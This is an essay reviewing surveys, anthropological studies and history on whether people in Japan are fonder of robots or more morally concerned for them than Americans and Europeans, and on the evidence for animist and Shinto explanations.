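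In the first experiment, 250 Americans and 143 Japanese people each saw a picture of one of three home robots. Jibo hardly looks human, Kuri looks slightly human, and Nadine is an android with humanlike skin and hair. The Americans' comfort fell from about 7.2 with Jibo and Kuri to 4.9 with Nadine. The Japanese scores fell too, from 6.2 to 5.5, but not significantly. Contrary to the popular claim, Americans were significantly more comfortable than the Japanese with the two simpler robots. The Japanese participants answered this survey in English, so they were probably not typical of the country.

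The second experiment used a Japanese translation and somewhat more Japanese participants, 193 alongside 200 Americans. It added a photograph of the woman on whom Nadine is modelled. Some participants learned that she was human and others that she was a robot, to see how they would react to a perfect copy of a person. The average comfort scores were:

| What participants saw | Americans | Japanese |
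|---|---|---|
| The woman, described as human | 8.35 | 7.42 |
| Kuri | 6.77 | 6.97 |
| The woman, described as a robot | 4.61 | 5.68 |
| Nadine | 3.34 | 5.19 |

Human likeness seems to bother people in both Japan and the United States, but Americans considerably more. In this table, Japanese participants were significantly less comfortable with Nadine than with Kuri, though the drop was about half as large as the Americans' (1.8 points against 3.4). This contradicts the paper's abstract, which says that human likeness lowers comfort among Americans "but not among Japanese participants".

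Castelo and Sarvary's explanation is close to the animist one. They propose that people in Japan already see some life in objects, so a humanlike machine is less of a threat to their sense of human uniqueness. To test this, they measured how alive, lively, organic and lifelike people thought robots were, on a scale from 1 to 5. The Japanese average was 2.56 and the American average was 2.23. They also measured familiarity with robots, as well as loneliness, because lonely people are more inclined to see objects as human.

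When they entered all of these into one statistical model, only country and perceived animacy predicted comfort. Each additional point of animacy went with 0.69 points more comfort, and Americans remained 0.77 points less comfortable than Japanese people who saw robots as equally alive. These figures make it possible to estimate how much of the national gap animacy accounts for:

gap in comfort = (0.33 × 0.69) + 0.77 ≈ 0.23 + 0.77 = 1.00

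Animacy therefore accounts for less than a quarter of the gap, and other differences between the two countries or samples account for the rest. Even that share is uncertain, because the researchers did not manipulate how alive the robots seemed. People may describe a robot as livelier because they feel comfortable with it. Castelo and Sarvary acknowledge that scores on this animacy scale are closely related to liking.

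The third experiment varied a robot's emotional abilities rather than its looks. The 201 American and 202 Japanese participants saw a picture of Pepper, a humanoid robot described as working in customer service. Some read that it could understand and express emotions, and others that it could not. Emotional abilities reduced the Americans' comfort from 6.78 to 5.86 and raised the Japanese score from 5.02 to 5.64, an increase of borderline statistical significance. The Americans were still at least as comfortable as the Japanese with both versions of Pepper.

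Participants also rated how far robots have minds, souls and consciousness, on an 11-point scale from "not at all" to "completely". The largest difference was for souls, where the Japanese average was 2.93 and the American average 0.71. This is some of the best evidence in any of these surveys for the first step of the animist explanation, that people in Japan are readier to see spirit in things. This evidence would be stronger if the researchers had shown that the Japanese and English words for "soul" mean much the same. The low Japanese average also suggests that most Japanese respondents were still doubtful that robots have souls.

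Among people who read about the emotional Pepper, those who attributed more mind, soul and consciousness to robots were slightly more comfortable with it. The correlation was 0.25 in Japan, where these beliefs accounted for about 6% of the variation in comfort, and 0.08 in the United States, which was not significantly different from zero. If animism makes people comfortable with robots, its influence does not seem strong.

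### Two reviews and a cleaning robot

In *Social Robots on a Global Stage*, Lim, Rooksby and Cross (2020) reviewed 50 studies of culture and robots and concluded that Japan's "robot mania" is far from established. Papadopoulos and Koulouglioti (2018) had earlier reviewed attitudes toward humanoid and animal-like robots in healthcare. Later researchers cite their review for the finding that people accept a robot more readily when its behaviour fits their own cultural norms, which is different from one nation being fonder of robots than another.

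The evidence on South Korea, another country with a reputation for welcoming robots, is mixed. In one study that Lim and colleagues describe, Korean parents were more willing than Japanese or Spanish parents to let a robot tutor their children. In another, greater knowledge of robots and exposure to them did not make Koreans more positive. Louie and colleagues cite a survey of students in which Koreans had more negative views of robots' social influence, and an experiment in which Chinese and Korean participants found sociable robots more likeable and trustworthy than Germans did. These findings need not contradict each other, since a parent could want a robot tutor for a child and still worry about how robots will affect society.

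Lim and colleagues also warn that many of the studies used different methods and had low statistical power, meaning that they were too small to detect differences reliably. A rough formula shows how serious this is. With *n*₁ people from one country and *n*₂ from another, the smallest true gap that a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting is about

*d* = 2.8 × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

With 47 French and 22 Japanese participants, the 2015 study could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.72 standard deviations or more, which is larger than most of the gaps researchers have found between countries. Detecting a gap of 0.2 would require almost 400 people in each country. If the true gap is 0.2, a study as small as the 2015 one will find a significant difference only when chance makes the gap look several times larger, and occasionally chance will also reverse its direction. Many studies of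 this size will therefore produce some striking results in both directions even if the countries hardly differ.

Kanya's 2024 thesis from Vienna, *Cultural Variations in Human Agent Interaction*, did not confirm Japan's reputation as an especially robot-friendly country. A 2026 review, *Speech-touch integration for affective human–robot interaction*, states that it remains unclear how and in which contexts culture shapes people's acceptance of social robots.

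In two comparisons, Germans were more accepting of robots than Japanese people were. In one, cited by Diana and colleagues, Japanese participants accepted and trusted domestic service robots less than Germans did but were no more anxious about them. The Japanese participants also attributed more capacity for experience, such as feeling fear, to the robots. In April 2026, *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* reported on 176 Germans and 169 Japanese people who had seen a picture of an autonomous street-cleaning robot. Both groups were generally happy to have the robot in their city. On a scale from 1 to 7, acceptance averaged 5.74 among Germans and 5.44 among Japanese people, a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations that only just reached statistical significance.

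The Japanese respondents reported clearly more fear of the robot than the Germans did and found it more threatening. The gap for emotional threat was about 0.55 standard deviations, larger than the gap in acceptance. The East Asian preference for the midpoints of rating scales may account for part of this. Germans gave low ratings for fear, disgust and threat and high ratings for joy, trust and acceptance, and the Japanese average was closer to the midpoint of 4 on all six. A habit of moderate answers would produce this pattern, making the Japanese look both more afraid of the robot and less willing to accept it. But it can't explain why the Japanese expected more enjoyment from the robot, because their average there was further from the midpoint than the Germans'.

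The researchers also used a statistical method that tries to infer causes from patterns in survey answers. Trust and social norms, such as whether other people would approve, seemed to matter most in both countries. Beyond that, German acceptance depended more directly on whether people thought the robot useful and interesting, while Japanese acceptance depended more on trust and fear. These inferences are tentative because they come from a single survey, but if they are right, the same acceptance score may mean rather different things in the two countries.

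### Why the results conflict

Researchers have favoured exposure to robots as an explanation for surprising results in this field, but it can account for opposite findings and so does not explain much. In 2005, Bartneck's team used it to explain why the Japanese were more worried than the Dutch. Diana and colleagues found the opposite and suggested that exposure might again be the reason, because it can make people critical of robots but can also make robots seem normal. Results for individuals are also mixed. Destephe and colleagues found that people familiar with robots felt warmer toward them, while MacDorman and colleagues found the reverse.

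Differences between the robots are a more promising explanation, because experimental evidence supports it. When Castelo and Sarvary changed the robot in the picture, the nationality that was more comfortable with it also changed. Differences between samples probably matter too, since researchers have compared students, professors, Aibo fans and paid survey respondents. It is harder to say how much attitudes have changed since 2005, because nobody in these studies asked comparable samples in the same countries the same questions many years apart.

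If people in Japan were dramatically fonder of robots than people elsewhere, most of these surveys should have shown it, even if their flaws and the differences between them made it harder to see. A large, general difference in acceptance is therefore unlikely. Smaller differences that depend on the robot remain possible, and the best supported is a milder reaction to humanlike robots in Japan.

These surveys do not rule out a difference in moral concern. Someone who believes that a robot has feelings may be less willing to own one, just as she would not want a pet she had no time for. The comparison of home robots suggests this, because the Japanese participants credited the robots with more capacity for experience and accepted them less. The medium-sized gap in moral concern that Ikari and colleagues found between Japan and the United States is therefore consistent with two decades of surveys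 in which the Japanese were often no fonder of robots than people elsewhere.

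## Objections to the animist explanation from anthropology and history

Surveys can measure how people in Japan feel about robots, but they can't show where the idea of an animist, robot-loving Japan came from. Many of the anthropologists, historians and philosophers who have studied that question doubt the animist explanation. They argue that government and industry helped create the image, that "animism" is not a single Japanese belief, that praising it distracts people from who profits from robots, and that people elsewhere also grow attached to objects.

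### How Japan got its image

In 2005 Aichi Prefecture, the centre of Japan's car industry, hosted a World Expo where about a hundred robots cleaned, gave directions, provided security and looked after children. Over 22 million people visited. In *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'*, Šabanović (2014) links the displays to a government plan to make "partner robots" for the general public a major growth industry. At the entrance to the Robot Pavilion, the organizers displayed *karakuri* dolls, mechanical figures from the Edo period (1600–1867), as forerunners of modern robots.

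Šabanović considers this an invented tradition, something recent that people present as old. The dolls were relatively obscure until the 1960s, when they regained attention as evidence against the accusation that Japan's technology depended on foreign inventions. In the 1930s, popular images of robots showed threatening machines arriving from abroad. This is a problem for the animist explanation, because Shinto was then closely tied to the state and its cult of the emperor, yet evidently did not make these robots look friendly.

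Kureha (2021), in *日本人とロボット* ("Japanese People and Robots"), traces the idea of techno-animism to a speech that the anthropologist Tadao Umesao gave to a world congress of industrial designers in Kyoto in 1973, a year before *The Buddha in the Robot*. Umesao said that as nature disappeared, the gods had begun to dwell in buildings, machines and tools. His evidence was that people hung New Year decorations on their cars and placed rice cakes in front of their telephones and televisions. Takuji Okuno used the word "techno-animism" in 1983, the earliest use that Kureha could find, and a guidebook for foreigners that Umesao edited introduced it abroad in 1985. So foreign writers who saw animism in Japan's machines were partly repeating what Japanese scholars had told them.

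Jennifer Robertson's book *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* is about the politics behind this image. According to a Japan Society review, she examines a blueprint by Prime Minister Shinzo Abe in which robots solve the problems of an ageing population, low birth rates and labour shortages. She finds similarities between this plan and right-wing wartime propaganda, and argues that it uses advanced technology to defend patriarchal values. Kureha adds that when she asked Japanese roboticists about women's work, some cut her off by calling it a Western way of thinking.

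Robertson's most telling example is PARO, a therapy robot that looks like a baby seal. Nanto City, where workers assemble it, gave PARO an entry in a family register, with its Japanese inventor as its father. Foreigners cannot have such a register unless they naturalize, however long they have lived in Japan. Robertson concludes that people in Japan give special treatment to members of the Japanese nation, whether human or robot, rather than to humans in general. If she is right, they should have less concern for a robot they see as foreign than for one they see as Japanese. Animism gives no reason to expect this difference, since a spirit can live in an imported tree as well as a native one.

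Robertson's political reading is compatible with her remark about robots in "the Shinto universe", because a government can promote a feeling that people already have. Roboticists also have their own reasons to talk about animism. One at Waseda University told Šabanović that a European at a conference had objected to his ideas about artificial minds. The roboticist attributed the disagreement to Japan's "strong animism idea", which made it a cultural difference rather than a mistake on his part. Šabanović's interviewees usually brought up culture themselves, though they knew she was comparing Japan with the United States.

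In one case from her interviews, designers expected people to feel moral concern for a robot because of a cartoon character, not because of spirits. The designers of the humanoid HRP-2 considered modelling it on Astro Boy but decided against it, mainly for technical reasons. One of them said they also feared complaints, because Astro Boy is a child and children should not have to work.

Promotion explains well why so many people believe that Japan loves robots. It explains less well what people in Japan feel, because after decades of promotion they are often no fonder of robots than people elsewhere. Promotion could still have affected moral concern, for example by surrounding children with robots that have names and families, but neither Šabanović nor Robertson set out to measure that.

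### Which animism?

The popular explanation treats Shinto as a surviving ancient belief that things are alive. Gygi replies that historians know very little about early Shinto. He traces the picture of a peaceful, egalitarian nature religion to a group of writers from the 1970s to the 1990s, whom the religion scholar Susumu Shimazono called "spiritual intellectuals". One of them, Takeshi Umehara, dated this "ancient Shinto" to the Jōmon period, which ended around 250 BC. Most of their account was speculation. Inken Prohl, a scholar of Japanese religion, thinks it highly improbable that the ancient Japanese had any belief system that one could usefully call animistic.

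Gygi also shows how weak evidence passes from one author to another. In 1993 a magazine reported on a "Buddhist Monk Machine" at a cemetery in Yokohama. Geraci took the example from the magazine, and Casper Bruun Jensen and Anders Blok took it from Geraci but described the machine as a Shinto priest. The people behind the machine gave a visiting journalist a more practical account, saying that it never forgot an anniversary, never made a mistake and did not charge. Gygi concludes that techno-animism is mostly a belief about what other people believe.

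Old religious stories can also mislead. According to one legend, a statue of the Buddha Amida stepped down from its altar in 1082 to walk with the priest Eikan, who was so astonished that he stopped. The story would have no point if people in medieval Japan had expected statues to move. Gygi argues that Japan has a long history of techniques for making objects seem alive, such as the ceremony that "opens" a statue's eyes, rather than a different understanding of which things are alive.

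Kureha breaks the theory into three claims: that Japanese people have an unusually animistic and friendly attitude to artefacts, that this attitude comes from a traditional harmony with nature, and that it will help humans and machines live together. The historical evidence for the second claim is weak. By the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, people in Japan had cut down so much forest that much of the countryside was bare, and the authorities later restricted logging and replanted trees for practical reasons. The religion scholar Ikuo Nakamura attributes memorial services for whales to awe and fear, although writers often cite them as a sign of kindness to animals.

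Kureha accepts part of the first claim. In one survey, Japanese students were more likely than British and Irish students to say that lifeless things have life or a soul, and another survey found a similar difference between Japanese and American students. This agrees with Castelo and Sarvary's finding of a large gap in answers about robots' souls. But Kureha points out that seeing a soul in something is different from being friendly to it. Someone who hits a television because the picture is bad treats it as alive but also attacks it. In Japanese folklore, old tools that acquire spirits sometimes take revenge on people, and a person who fears that may treat her tools well for her own sake rather than theirs.

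The distinction weakens the last step of the animist argument, from seeing a spirit in a robot to feeling moral concern for it, even if people in Japan are more animistic. But people who see a soul in a robot could still be more likely to think that harming it is wrong.

### Funerals for robot dogs

The memorial services for Sony's AIBO dogs are the best-known evidence that people in Japan attribute spirits to robots. Sony launched AIBO in 1999, and the first 5,000 in Japan sold out in twenty minutes. Owners dressed their dogs and met to watch them play, and many felt that theirs had its own personality or heart. In 2006 Sony discontinued AIBO and stopped repairing it, which left many owners distraught. A former Sony employee, Nobuyuki Norimatsu, then founded a repair company called A-FUN. Its staff call repairs "surgery" and the dogs that supply spare parts "organ donors".

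Some owners found it hard to give up a robot dog for parts, even when it was beyond repair. To help them, Norimatsu approached Bungen Ōi, a Buddhist priest he had heard on local radio, and in 2015 Ōi began to hold memorial services, or *kuyō*. *Toward an Affective Sense of Life* (White and Katsuno, 2021) describes the sixth service, which White attended in 2018. About fifty people faced 109 robot dogs on a three-tiered altar covered in white linen. Ōi chanted from the Lotus Sutra to comfort the robots' spirits and walked along the rows waving prayer beads to free the spirits from their mechanical bodies. He then read a prayer for them and spoke informally about what people can learn from robots. A small humanoid robot recited the closing sutra. Afterwards, A-FUN's employees, who outnumbered the owners, packed the dogs into boxes and sent them away for parts.

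Ōi wrote the prayer himself, although priests normally use set verses. His text covers dynamite, radium and the history of cybernetics, and it includes the line "There is no difference between inanimate and animate objects." Ōi also credits the Japanese with a special sensibility that could save civilization, the kind of claim that critics of techno-animism dislike. But his Japanese phrase for the spirit in the machine leaves open whether there is one.

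White and Katsuno tried to find out exactly what people believed, but the answers were mostly jokes. Ōi said that AIBO had finally made him feel the truth of the Buddhist teaching that everything has buddha-nature, which he had never understood by thinking. When they asked how a robot dog had done this, he smiled and said "divine mercy". He also explained the services as a form of play. Another robot enthusiast, a technology consultant, said that his possessions have spirits because he wants to think so. White and Katsuno conclude that these people have learned to enjoy treating AIBO as both artificial and alive, and feel no need to decide which it is.

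Sony's engineers had worked to produce this feeling. They wanted AIBO to have a "sense of life", so they designed it to show love for its owners but sometimes say nasty things back to them. They also gave it four stages of development, from childhood to adulthood, to which its owners added death.

White and Katsuno quote the priest at length and owners very little, so their study is better evidence of what the organizers think than of what owners think. The anthropologist Akinori Kubo spent time with AIBO owners, and Gygi retells one of his stories, in which an AIBO pushed its head through a paper screen. The developers would have called this a sensor failure, but the owner put it down to the dog's reckless personality. Even so, the owners Kubo met found AIBO an "enigmatic existence" and did not say that it had life in the ordinary sense.

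The services also belong to an older tradition of rites for objects. People in Japan have held ceremonies for sewing needles worn out by years of work since at least the Edo period, drawing on folk traditions as well as Buddhism. They have also held them for dolls, including "bride dolls", which some families offer after losing a child, and dolls that serve as a substitute body to protect a baby from harm. AIBO is closer to a doll than to a needle, but its owners mourn it as itself, whereas a doll often stands in for a person. The rites have also changed over the centuries, and some scholars connect their growth in the late twentieth century with temples' need for new income.

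The AIBO services are therefore poor evidence for a specifically Shinto explanation, since the priest, the sutra and the doctrine are all Buddhist. They are better evidence of moral concern, because people who feel they owe a robot a proper farewell are treating it as more than property. But the robot is then sent to be taken apart, and the service is partly meant to make this acceptable to the owner. The concern may still be real, since people also respect the dead whose organs they donate. However, the services suggest that it is about how people part with a robot, and we can infer little from them about what people may do to one that still works.

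### Who profits from the spirit

Karl Marx used the word "fetishism" for the way people treat goods as if they had powers of their own and lose sight of the human relationships behind them. The anthropologist Alf Hornborg has described this fetishism as a corrupted form of animism. The worry about social robots is that people who focus on a robot's spirit may forget to ask who controls the robot and who makes money from it.

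AIBO's owners needed A-FUN for repairs because Sony had stopped doing them. Norimatsu and Ōi deny that the memorial services are motivated by money, but Norimatsu believes they contributed to his company's success and to Sony's decision to bring the robot dog back in 2018. A Sony executive says the new model's "essence" is on servers, where its "primary deity" resides. White and Katsuno, who are sympathetic to the owners, warn that companies could use such attachments to collect data about people's feelings.

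Another objection is that some robots that appear autonomous have human operators. Gray (2026), in *Living with Robots, Life with Robots*, a study of Japanese groups that promote coexistence with robots, draws on a job at 1X, a company that builds humanoids for the home. Remote operators there controlled robots that users thought were acting on their own, so anyone who sensed a spirit in such a robot may have been responding to an employee's actions. *Staging the Robot*, based on fourteen months in laboratories in Japan and Britain, similarly criticizes the Japanese state, industry, media and academia for presenting care robots as already safe and reliable while often overlooking their intended users.

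Owners may still care about their robots, and may know that a company designed them to be lovable. But a company can increase concern for its products by making them seem needy. Kureha cites a set of British principles for robotics, which warns that manufacturers might claim a robot has needs and then charge its owner for meeting them.

### Attachment outside Japan

People in other countries also treat objects as if they were alive. The anthropologist Alfred Gell wrote of "vehicular animism" among Western drivers, who know that a car has no will but feel that it has broken down out of spite. In 2017 Gygi went to a dance performance in London with several child-sized robots, and the audience made loud noises of endearment whenever one fell over. His Japanese friend Jun liked the robots better than the human dancers. He found them cuter than children or animals because they had no ego and asked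 nothing of anyone, not because he sensed a spirit in them. This attitude is almost the opposite of moral concern, since people can easily enjoy such a being without owing it anything.

Laboratory research also shows that people in many places see living creatures in moving geometric shapes and respond socially to computers. Kureha cautions that these reactions are mostly automatic and that nobody tries to feed the shapes. People in different places could still differ in how far they act on these reactions or are willing to defend them when asked.

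Sales of PARO, a robot seal, may reflect such a difference. Šabanović reported in 2014 that people in about thirty countries used it. About 60% of those sold in Japan had gone to private homes, while buyers elsewhere were mostly institutions. But price, marketing or the way each country organizes care for the elderly could also explain this pattern.

### Habits without beliefs

Defenders of the animist explanation can answer that most of these objections concern belief, which the explanation does not require. An atheist may lower his voice in a church because he grew up doing so. If respect for objects is a similar habit, low rates of professed religion in Japan do not refute the explanation.

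Jensen and Blok (2013), in *Techno-animism in Japan*, argue that a robot can express a Shinto-influenced relationship with the nonhuman world whatever its users say they believe. They draw on the idea of a "cosmogram", a concrete thing or practice that shows people how the world fits together, as opposed to a set of ideas. They want to use Japanese examples to rethink Western ideas about nature and technology. Because they look for techno-animist thinking in the West as well as in Japan, their position is broader than the popular animist explanation but less useful for explaining a difference between countries.

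Gygi rejects Jensen and Blok's "Shinto cosmogram", partly because several of their examples are Buddhist. But some of his own evidence supports their argument. In traditional Japanese arts, students greet their instrument at the beginning and end of training, and they handle and dispose of valuable ones according to ritual rules. These habits of respect require no stated belief. However, they apply to particular treasured objects, so they may not carry over to a new robot.

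The people Gray interviewed in 2025 often explained their work in religious terms. One researcher at Waseda University said that "consciously or unconsciously" people in Japan feel something like a spirit in robots. A colleague described Shinto as a way of life that teaches respect for various elements of life, including robots. Gray treats such statements as the language these groups use to understand and justify their work, not as proof that Japan has a single worldview. That seems right, especially since the laboratory gets its funding from a government programme that aims to have robots living alongside people by 2050.

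The most direct expressions of moral concern that Gray reports do not depend on Shinto. The chief executive of a robotics software company said that current AI systems must be "very bored" because they perceive so little of the world, and he thought their makers had a responsibility to do better. An older man in Tokyo who lives with a furry companion robot called SAKURA said he could not imagine life without her. He said he feels that she has a heart, but that a computer created it. He also thought Japanese people might be more ready than others to accept a robot as family.

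His experience outside the home was less encouraging, and he remembers shops that disapproved of robot owners. He volunteers for Robot Friendly, a project that gives blue stickers to shops and cafés that welcome people with their robots. The stickers would be unnecessary if people in Japan accepted robots automatically.

Researchers have to test an explanation based on habit by looking at what people do. They could ask people in Japan whether they have taken part in rites for needles, dolls or cars, ask separately about their beliefs, and see whether those who took part are more reluctant to damage a robot. They would need to compare people of similar age and temperament, because someone who holds a ceremony for a doll may be more careful with everything.

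The rival explanations are testable too. If promotion matters, concern should rise after a campaign, especially among people who saw it. If Robertson is right about national membership, Japanese participants should object more to the abuse of a robot when told it comes from Nanto than when told it comes from Boston. If the feeling depends mainly on the robot's design, people who have lived with the same model for the same length of time should mourn it about equally in Japan and the United States, whether or not a priest is involved.

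## Direct comparisons of moral concern in Japan and the United States

Ikari and colleagues carried out the first large survey of whether people in Japan and the United States think it is wrong to mistreat a robot. They also asked respondents about animism, anthropocentrism, religion and experience of robots, which let them test whether animism explains the difference between the countries. The Japanese respondents were more concerned about robots than the Americans but no more animistic, so animism, at least as the researchers measured it, can't explain the difference.

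### Thirteen ways to mistreat a robot

Psychologists often study moral judgment with short descriptions of somebody hurting or insulting another person. Ikari and colleagues adapted thirteen of these by replacing the victim with a robot. In some, a person physically harms a robot by repeatedly firing a pellet gun at it in the woods, swerving a car to run it over by the roadside, or leaving it out in the rain. In others, someone yells at a robot because the food it made tastes bad, makes fun of its drawing, or tells it that it is too ugly to be at the entrance. Respondents rated how unacceptable each act was on a scale from 1 to 7.

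Including insults makes the questionnaire more informative, because calling a robot ugly doesn't damage anyone's property. In both countries, people who objected to some of the acts also tended to object to the rest, so the scores probably don't just reflect concern for property. They could still reflect disapproval of the abuser's character, which doesn't require concern for the robot.

The survey company Qualtrics recruited adults up to age 60 and screened out those who answered too fast or failed an attention check. The survey pictured three humanoid robots (Armar, HRP-2 and Nao). In earlier research by members of the team, Japanese and Western adults had reacted similarly to these robots' appearance, so the choice of pictures probably did not favour either country.

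The paper gives averages only in standardised units, where zero is the average of all 3,781 respondents. Japanese respondents averaged 0.25 and Americans −0.27. On average, Americans minded the acts less than Japanese respondents did, but these figures don't show whether Americans thought the acts were acceptable.

The effect size of 0.54 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.48 to 0.61, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. Still, if each country's answers follow a bell curve, the two curves overlap by about 73%. The American answers were much more spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.14 against 0.77 for the Japanese answers. With equal spreads, the overlap would be about 79%.

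The difference in spread also suggests that Japan may stand out mainly because few people there think it is fine to abuse a robot, and not because many are deeply concerned. If the answers followed bell curves with these widths, about 14% of Americans but only 1% of Japanese people would score more than 1.5 standard deviations below the overall average, while about 6% of Americans and 5% of Japanese people would score that far above it. Real answers on a seven-point scale don't follow bell curves exactly, so these percentages are approximate.

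### Who was more concerned

The survey measured several traits that might explain the gap. The last two columns of the table show how many standard deviations concern rises or falls when a trait rises by one standard deviation and the other traits in the model stay the same.

| Trait | Difference between countries (*d*) | Link with concern, US | Link with concern, Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animism | 0.02, not significant | −0.07 | 0.19 |
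| Anthropocentrism | 0.34, US higher | −0.22 | −0.06 |
| Supernatural belief | 1.07, US higher | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| Empathic concern for other people | 0.67, US higher | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Experience of robots | 0.01, not significant | −0.14 | −0.08 |

Only 2% of the Japanese respondents named Shinto as their religion, while 19% were Buddhist and 74.5% said they were not religious. Among the Americans, 62% were Christian. Because such labels are a poor guide to religious life in Japan, Ikari and colleagues relied on questions about supernatural beliefs and about visits to religious places.

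People who believed more in the supernatural showed slightly less moral concern for robots in the United States and slightly more in Japan. These links disappeared once the researchers controlled for animism and anthropocentrism, which suggests that belief matters mainly because it is associated with those values. In Japan, people who believed more in the supernatural were considerably more animistic, with a correlation of 0.55.

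Visits to shrines and temples are more relevant to the idea that ritual passes on respect for things even to people without religious beliefs. In Japan, people who made more visits were only slightly more animistic (0.13) and no more concerned about robots (−0.01). This is evidence against the idea but doesn't refute it, because the question counted every visit, including sightseeing trips, and did not ask about rites for dolls, needles or other objects.

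Empathy for other people was the best predictor of moral concern for robots in both countries. Among people with similar scores on the other traits, women were more concerned than men, by 0.22 standard deviations in the United States and 0.35 in Japan. These differences are roughly half as large as the difference between the two countries.

The results for experience with robots count against the idea that people in Japan care more about robots because they grow up around friendly ones. Respondents in the two countries reported equal experience, and those with more experience showed less concern. However, the measure had only three questions, about watching robot-related media, touching robots, and building or programming them, and the answers were less consistent with one another in Japan. Ikari and colleagues also point out that Japanese respondents may not have counted characters such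 as Doraemon as robots.

### How much anthropocentrism explains

Ikari and colleagues describe anthropocentrism as the main driver of the difference between the countries. A rough calculation, which is not in their paper, suggests that it explains only a small part. Americans scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on anthropocentrism, and each standard deviation went with 0.22 less concern in the United States:

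0.34 × 0.22 ≈ 0.07

The gap in average concern was 0.52 on the same scale, so anthropocentrism would account for about a seventh of it. With the weaker Japanese link of 0.06, it would account for about 4%.

Empathy makes the gap harder to explain. The Americans described themselves as more empathic, and more empathic people in both countries were more concerned about robots. If the countries had differed only in empathy, the Americans should have been nearly 0.2 standard deviations more concerned than the Japanese. Across everything the survey measured, the differences that would make the Japanese more concerned roughly cancel out those that would make the Americans more concerned, which leaves about half a standard deviation unexplained.

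Anthropocentrism may widen the gap in moral concern for robots between Japan and the United States. Belief in human superiority is associated with much less concern among Americans but with little difference among the Japanese. The published figures imply a national gap of about 0.65 among people one standard deviation above the average in anthropocentrism, and about 0.3 among people one standard deviation below it. But anthropocentrism doesn't explain why Americans who reject human superiority would still be less concerned than Japanese people who also reject it.

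These calculations also assume that the links are causal, which the survey cannot show. Disliking the fuss over a kicked robot might lead someone to agree more strongly that humans matter most.

### Errors and gaps in the comparison

The main text gives the link between anthropocentrism and concern in Japan as 0.06, but an appendix gives −0.06. The negative figure is almost certainly right, because the confidence interval in the appendix runs from −0.10 to −0.02 and the effect is described as negative in the same sentence as the positive figure. The results for the two empathy scales, empathic concern and perspective-taking, also seem to be swapped between the text and the table.

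The effect of country in the main statistical model is −0.01, probably because Ikari and colleagues standardised each country's scores separately for this analysis, although the note under the table doesn't say so. That would set the average in both countries to zero and remove the gap before the analysis began. The other coefficients support this reading, because together they imply an average concern of about zero for Americans, not −0.27. The model can therefore show what is associated with concern within each country, but not what explains the difference between them. The near-zero effect of country isn't evidence that religion and values explain the whole gap.

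A more serious problem is that the study did not include human victims for comparison. Several of the thirteen acts are rude as well as harmful, and some people might object to yelling and mockery whoever the target is. If such objections are stronger in Japan, Japanese participants would score higher without caring more about robots. Ikari and colleagues adjusted for empathy to deal with this, but empathy differs from standards of polite behaviour. Researchers could ask about the same acts against a person, a dog and a vase, and check whether the national gap is larger for the robot.

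The researchers also report no test of measurement invariance, so it is unclear whether the questions worked the same way in both languages. In the appendix, the person with the pellet gun is a schoolgirl in English but "a person" in Japanese, and readers might forgive a schoolgirl more easily. The appendix also pairs several English questions about empathy with Japanese questions about something else. These differences may be errors in the appendix, since the main text describes the pellet-gun story without the schoolgirl. But if respondents did see different questions about empathy, the American lead on that trait means very little.

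Answering habits could also have affected the results. The Japanese answers were less spread out on almost every scale, as would happen if people avoided the ends of the scale. The standardised figures don't show whether this raised or lowered the Japanese scores for concern.

Careless answers may also have contributed to the national gap. After Qualtrics had done its checks, the researchers removed 222 people from the American sample and only 46 from the Japanese one. Some had left answers blank or lived elsewhere, and others had typed answers such as "11579" when asked about their religion or occupation. If more careless respondents also remained in the American sample, their random ratings would have pulled its average toward the midpoint, exaggerating the gap if most people rated the acts as unacceptable. Ikari and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could check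 for both problems.

Researchers could also improve the comparison by asking directly about moral standing and protection. In 2019, *Measurement of Moral Concern for Robots* introduced a questionnaire that does this, and in an online survey of 200 people its scores predicted intentions to behave helpfully. *Measurement of Moral Concern for Robots (MCRS)* (2024), an expert review for the HRI Scale Database, found that the developers had met only five of thirteen guidelines for building a scale. They had reported its reliability and tested its validity, but had not defined moral concern, listed the final questions or confirmed the scale's structure on further data. Researchers would need to address these omissions before using the scale to compare countries.

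### What the animism score measured

The finding that Japanese and American respondents were equally animistic depends on which questions count as animism. Ikari and colleagues combined eight questions about objects with fifteen about anthropomorphism, after dropping the part of the Japanese scale closest to Shinto. The eight questions cover, for instance, whether old clothes keep part of their previous owner's soul and whether people give names to the things around them. The fifteen cover the minds of machines, mountains and the wind, but also of cows, fish, reptiles and insects. Believing that cheetahs have emotions is hardly animism, but it could give a person a fairly high score.

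The researchers justified the merger with Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer a set of questions, which was 0.90 or higher in both countries. But alpha rises with the number of questions, so a 23-question scale can have a high alpha even if it measures two different things. The merger does not hide a national difference, since the countries did not differ significantly on either set of questions, but it could affect the measured relationship between animism and concern.

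*Religiosity differently influences moral attitude for robots in the US and Japan* (Ikari, Sato and colleagues, 2022) is an earlier version of the study, with the same number of respondents. According to its abstract, more animistic people showed more concern for robots, and the effect was larger in Japan. In the published version, the link in the United States is slightly negative. The results may differ because the published version combined animism with anthropomorphism, which was a change from the original plan. If so, the negative American result would have more to do with anthropomorphism than with seeing spirits in things.

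The American link is also mostly indirect. Animism and concern had a correlation of −0.25 in the United States, but adjusting for the other traits reduced the link to −0.07. Americans who scored high on animism also reported more experience with robots (0.46), and people with more experience were less concerned. It therefore seems unlikely that seeing life in things makes Americans callous toward robots. *Predicting the moral consideration of artificial intelligences* found that techno-animism was among the strongest predictors of moral consideration. Animism about machines may matter more for moral concern than seeing minds in oceans and insects.

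In Japan, the positive link between animism and concern could be partly due to the questions themselves. One asks whether people feel pity when they throw away a thing they have used for a long time. People who agree are already expressing something close to moral concern for an object, so it is not surprising that they also object to people throwing rocks at a robot.

Separating the ideas that the merged score combines may help explain the national difference. In *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks*, Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2022) distinguish three tendencies: explaining what a robot does by its mental states, placing it closer to the category of humans, and attributing a spirit to it. To measure the first, they showed people scenes with the humanoid robot iCub and asked how well two kinds of description fitted. For example,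 one might say that iCub was scanning its surroundings, and the other that it was interested in the objects.

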